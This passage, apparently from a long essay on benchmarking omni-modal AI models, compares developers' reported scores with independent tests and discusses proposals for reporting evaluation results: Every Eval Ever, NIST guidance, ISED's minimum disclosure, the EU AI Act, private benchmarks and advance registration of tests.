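The results also give an outside check on Alibaba's claims. On OmniVChat-Bench, Alibaba's own test of simulated video calls, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 23 points. On the fairly similar task here, it scored 57.3 against Gemini's 58.8, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't show that Alibaba's score was wrong, because Tencent competes with Alibaba and the two tests reward somewhat different things. But it suggests that the 23-point lead depends more on the specifics of OmniVChat-Bench than on how well the models handle video calls in general.

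Sixteen of the 30 configurations are proprietary: 12 versions of Gemini, two Qwen models and two from ByteDance. None is from OpenAI. A shared harness produces a full table for the models it tests, but the tester still chooses which models to include.

Another difference is that the proprietary models ran in their default thinking mode, while many of the open-weight models answered without thinking first. The thinking version of Qwen3-Omni scored 9.1 points higher than the ordinary version.

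### Cost, funding and retired models

AHELM tested 17 systems on about 672,000 items in total and did not repeat the runs to estimate margins of error because of the cost. However, the margin of error from the choice of questions can be estimated from a single run. It is about three points on MELD, which is enough to make many of the places in the rankings uncertain.

Evaluators can save money by using fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues pick items that represent the rest of a dataset. Across six versions of the LLaVA model, scores on four of the shortened tests correlated with scores on the full tests at 0.87 to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues recommend the short versions for checking progress during development, but not for comparing different families of models.

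Google and Hitachi supported the work on AHELM, and Microsoft and OpenAI helped with computing. Two of the four had models in the ranking, and Google's came first. I see no sign that this affected the results, which include poor scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on safety and bias, and others can check them against the models' published replies. But tests on this scale depend on sponsors, and few sponsors have more interest in them than the models' developers.

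The team described AHELM as a "living benchmark" to which it would add new models and datasets. AHELM is part of HELM, which Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes as an open-source framework for testing language and multimodal models. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, nine months after AHELM came out. Volunteers keep the software and existing leaderboards available but won't add new results, so AHELM's ranking can't include Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash or any other model released since then.

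Outsiders can still run the code on newer models, but HELM warns that some tests may stop working as companies change or withdraw their services. This has already affected AU-Harness. Nguyen and colleagues mark their results for GPT-4o mini Audio, and the scores from their judge, GPT-4o mini, as dating from before the models were withdrawn. GPT-4o mini Audio also has no score on one test of emotional speech because Microsoft's content filter interfered.

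Saved replies solve part of this problem, since a tester can apply a new parser or judge to them years later. They don't help with a new benchmark, because nobody can run it on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

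## Proposed rules for reporting test results

Readers depend on earlier testers' records for models that developers have withdrawn. Several groups have proposed rules for what testers should record and publish. These rules would make published scores much easier to compare, but would do little about scores that developers don't publish.

### Every Eval Ever

LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different harnesses. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard file format that records details such as the harness alongside each score, and they run a public database of results in that format. The project began in February 2026, and testers can also send their results to a model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval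 Ever results to Hugging Face*.

Each file covers one test run of one model and must identify the model, the test, the testing software, the metric and the source of the result. The temperature, the number of attempts and the margin of error are optional. A second, optional file can hold every prompt and reply, and the method used to extract each answer. Alibaba reported a MELD score of 57.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni without giving the metric, the prompt or the extraction method. A complete record would include all three.

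Saved replies can also explain a strange score. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's tests on three models and compared the results with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official replies from Pythia, an open model, were blank, and HELM had scored them all as zero. The rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score.

The team kept the list of required fields short so that the database could include older results with missing details. As a result, many fields are empty. On average across the 31 formats in which the results arrived, only 23% of records give the temperature. Over 98% of all records don't identify the service that ran the model.

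By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These totals don't show that developers have adopted the format, since about 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for reading research papers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of sources. However, developers of the Drupal website software chose the format for their own AI tests, according to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partially supports multimodal tests.

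### Government guidance and laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its testing guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary. The guidance is for technical staff at developers, customers and outside evaluators who test language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST recommends that testers report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

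In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the EU published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft. Under this guidance, outside evaluators should decide what to measure before running any tests. If they adjust a prompt or a scoring rule between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Such a record would show how many prompts an evaluator tried before reporting the best result.

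The network also sensibly proposes that models always be scored the same way, but that their prompts can differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes the minimum information that everyone who tests models, including developers, should share. The table compares this proposal with the Every Eval Ever format.

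| Detail | Every Eval Ever | ISED's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and developer required | Version and settings |
| Prompt | Optional | Included |
| Attempts | Optional | Whether the result reflects one try or many |
| Scoring | Required | Formula or code, and the prompt and version of any AI judge |
| Uncertainty | Optional | Confidence interval in almost every case |
| Tester's link to the developer | Recorded with the source | Included |
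| Tests run but not reported | No field | Not mentioned |

Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers the documents that developers publish about their models. Its main template requires only the field that identifies the model, and the evaluation field is optional. But anyone can write a stricter version, called a profile, for a particular use, and the draft includes a more detailed one. A group of large customers could write a profile that requires developers to list every test they ran. NIST plans to submit the finished template to the committees that write international standards, which would also be voluntary.

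A standard template would add some basic information that is often missing. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reports, found that developers often publish a benchmark's name and score without explaining what the benchmark measures.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. It doesn't require scores on ordinary tests, such as tests of speech or image understanding.

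Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's testing and "the results of its evaluation", and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk". The article doesn't specify whether the results must include every test, and it doesn't require developers to publish them.

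The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That chapter covers severe risks, such as help with making weapons, so a poor score for recognising emotions would probably fall outside it.

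### Publishing a test's design but not its content

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise for private tests, which is to keep a test's content secret but publish its design. The content is mainly the questions and answers, while the design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

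The proposed rules follow the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy, because a tester who uses a company's online service has to send the company every question.

Secrecy about how a test works can also discourage tuning. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and secretly picks one at random. If audio could count for either 30% or 70% of the total score, a developer that neglects it risks a very poor result, so it has a reason to work on both audio and images. In the economic model, keeping the choice secret can work better than announcing the weights if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths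 better than the evaluator does.

Alibaba's model did much better on LongSpeechGeneration, an in-house speech test, than on the public SwanBench-Speech. If the in-house test's design were public, readers could see whether the two tests differ in length or style. Outsiders could also write new texts to the same specification and see whether Alibaba's model still wins, which would be the most useful check. They still couldn't confirm the original score, find errors in the test itself, or tell whether Alibaba had trained the model on similar texts.

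Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about scoring rules. They first treat the rules as content that should stay secret, but their conclusion calls for public "scoring methods". Publishing the rules seems better. OmniVChat-Bench marks down short correct answers, and readers can object to this only because He and colleagues published the rule. However, developers can tune their models to a public rule.

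ISED suggests publishing some of the questions and holding back the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. ISED proposes holding back a large share, because developers can use released questions to generate similar training material. It also suggests that impartial outside bodies keep the hidden questions.

NIST has started a programme called AITE that tests models on data developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, and NIST warns against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few tests.

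### Checking a multimodal test before release

The survey by Li and colleagues includes a validity checklist for people who make multimodal benchmarks, to use before release. It builds on their analysis of what makes comparisons between benchmarks invalid, which covers four main problems:

- A model can answer from one kind of data alone, for example from the transcript without the voice.
- A model sees information that it wouldn't have in real use, such as the end of a video when it is supposed to react live.
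- The simulated environment limits what a test of an interactive model can measure.
- Language models both write the test and judge the answers, so their biases can affect both stages. On ODUbench, for instance, Alibaba models wrote the scripts and scored the most important part of the answers.

Makers of benchmarks can measure the first problem. The image benchmark MMStar uses two figures:

- multimodal gain = score with images − score without images
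- multimodal leakage = score without images − score of the original text-only model (or zero, if this is negative)

Suppose a model scores 60 with the images and 45 without them, while the text model it was built from scores 35. The gain is 15 points, so the images account for only a quarter of the score. The leakage is 10 points, which suggests the model saw some of the questions during multimodal training.

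The first formula also works for audio. In Jing and Laban's test of GPT-audio on MELD with the minimal prompt, the gain from the recording was −1.7 points.

### Fifteen tests and six published scores

Suppose a developer runs 15 tests on a new omni-modal model and publishes six of the scores. The model matches its main competitor on average, but its lead varies from test to test with a standard deviation of five points. If the developer publishes the six best results, the model will appear to lead by about 4.6 points. On the nine unpublished tests, it trails by about 3.1 points.

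| Proposal | Would the public learn about the other nine? | What it would add to the six |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Only if the developer submits them too | Metric, software and source, and perhaps every reply |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Only if the developer volunteers them | Margins of error and more careful claims |
| International network's guidance | Only if the tester volunteers them | A stated purpose and a log of changes |
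| ISED's minimum | No | Settings, confidence intervals and conflicts of interest |
| NIST's model template | Only under a stricter profile | Whatever details the developer includes |
| EU AI Act | No, though the AI Office might | Nothing that readers can see |
| Public design, private content | No | An explanation of any private tests |
| Validity checklist | No | Better tests |
| Advance registration | Yes, if the developer registered all 15 | Evidence of when the developer chose them |

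Every Eval Ever can't easily fill this gap because each file describes a single run. If the developer submits six files and leaves out nine, the six don't show that any are missing. Adding a field for the total number of tests would be simple, but the project's rules make it unlikely. A new field must already have appeared in some testing software or published result, and most contributors must think it necessary for understanding or reusing a score.

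Reporting just the total number of tests run would help readers. If they knew that the developer had run 15 tests, and roughly how much leads vary, they could calculate that picking the best six might alone produce a lead of 4.6 points. This is the worst case, since the developer may have picked the six for another reason. Singh and colleagues asked the Arena for a similar count of private variants.

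### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers enter clinical trials in a public registry before the trials begin, and leading journals refuse to publish unregistered ones. Readers can then see when a result is missing, because the registry lists the trial. An AI developer could do the same by listing its tests, with their versions, settings and metrics, before running them on the final model. After release, it would add a score to each entry or explain why there isn't one. The explanations matter because there might be a good reason for some of the nine missing results, such as a faulty answer key.

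Registration would be easier to cheat on in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial can take years and involve hundreds of patients, so it is hard to hide. An AI developer can run 15 tests privately in a few days and then register only the six on which its model scored best. Developers also test their models throughout training, so they usually have a good idea of the results before the model is final.

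Developers could register the tests for their next model when they release the current one, before they can have seen the next model's scores. If Alibaba had done this when it released Qwen2.5-Omni, it would have had to report a MELD score for the next model or explain why it had dropped the test. An outside body could also run the registered tests, though only on models it can access.

### Objections and replies

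If the list of tests is fixed a year ahead, developers also know what to train for. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. Truong and colleagues would regularly replace the hidden questions. This stops developers from memorising them but not from practising on similar ones, as He and colleagues showed with OmniVChat-Bench. Requiring developers to disclose every test they run avoids part of this problem, because they don't all have to run the same tests. However, it could discourage them from running tests they expect to do badly on.

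Cost is a weaker objection. Batzner and colleagues estimate that running a text test with 1,000 short questions costs between about 2 cents and $1.60, depending on the model and on whether another model judges the answers. Tests of agents cost far more. But the developer in the example has already paid for all 15 tests, so the only extra work is writing up the other nine.

Documentation takes staff time, and Amironesei and Dunietz accept that it can delay a release. They recommend writing it during development instead of at the end, and say that many organisations, especially in industry, told NIST that a standard template would reduce the work. Every Eval Ever includes software that converts the logs of three common harnesses.

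Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold some details. A test might contain customers' recordings, or its name might reveal an unannounced product. ISED would give different amounts of information to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. In the example, the developer could give an auditor all 15 results and publish only the number of tests and a general description of each. Secrecy can't justify hiding a poor score on a public benchmark such as MELD, since anyone with access to the model could run the test.

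The proposals' main weakness is enforcement. Batzner and colleagues can reject a file with a missing field, but they can't make developers submit files. NIST's drafts and the international guidance are voluntary. California's law requires results only for catastrophic risks, and under the EU's law developers give information to regulators instead of readers. In medicine, journals can enforce registration because researchers need to publish in them. AI developers can announce models on their own websites, so the pressure would have to come from organisations whose approval they want. A leaderboard could refuse to include a model unless its developer provides a full list of tests, and a government or large company could ask for that list before buying.
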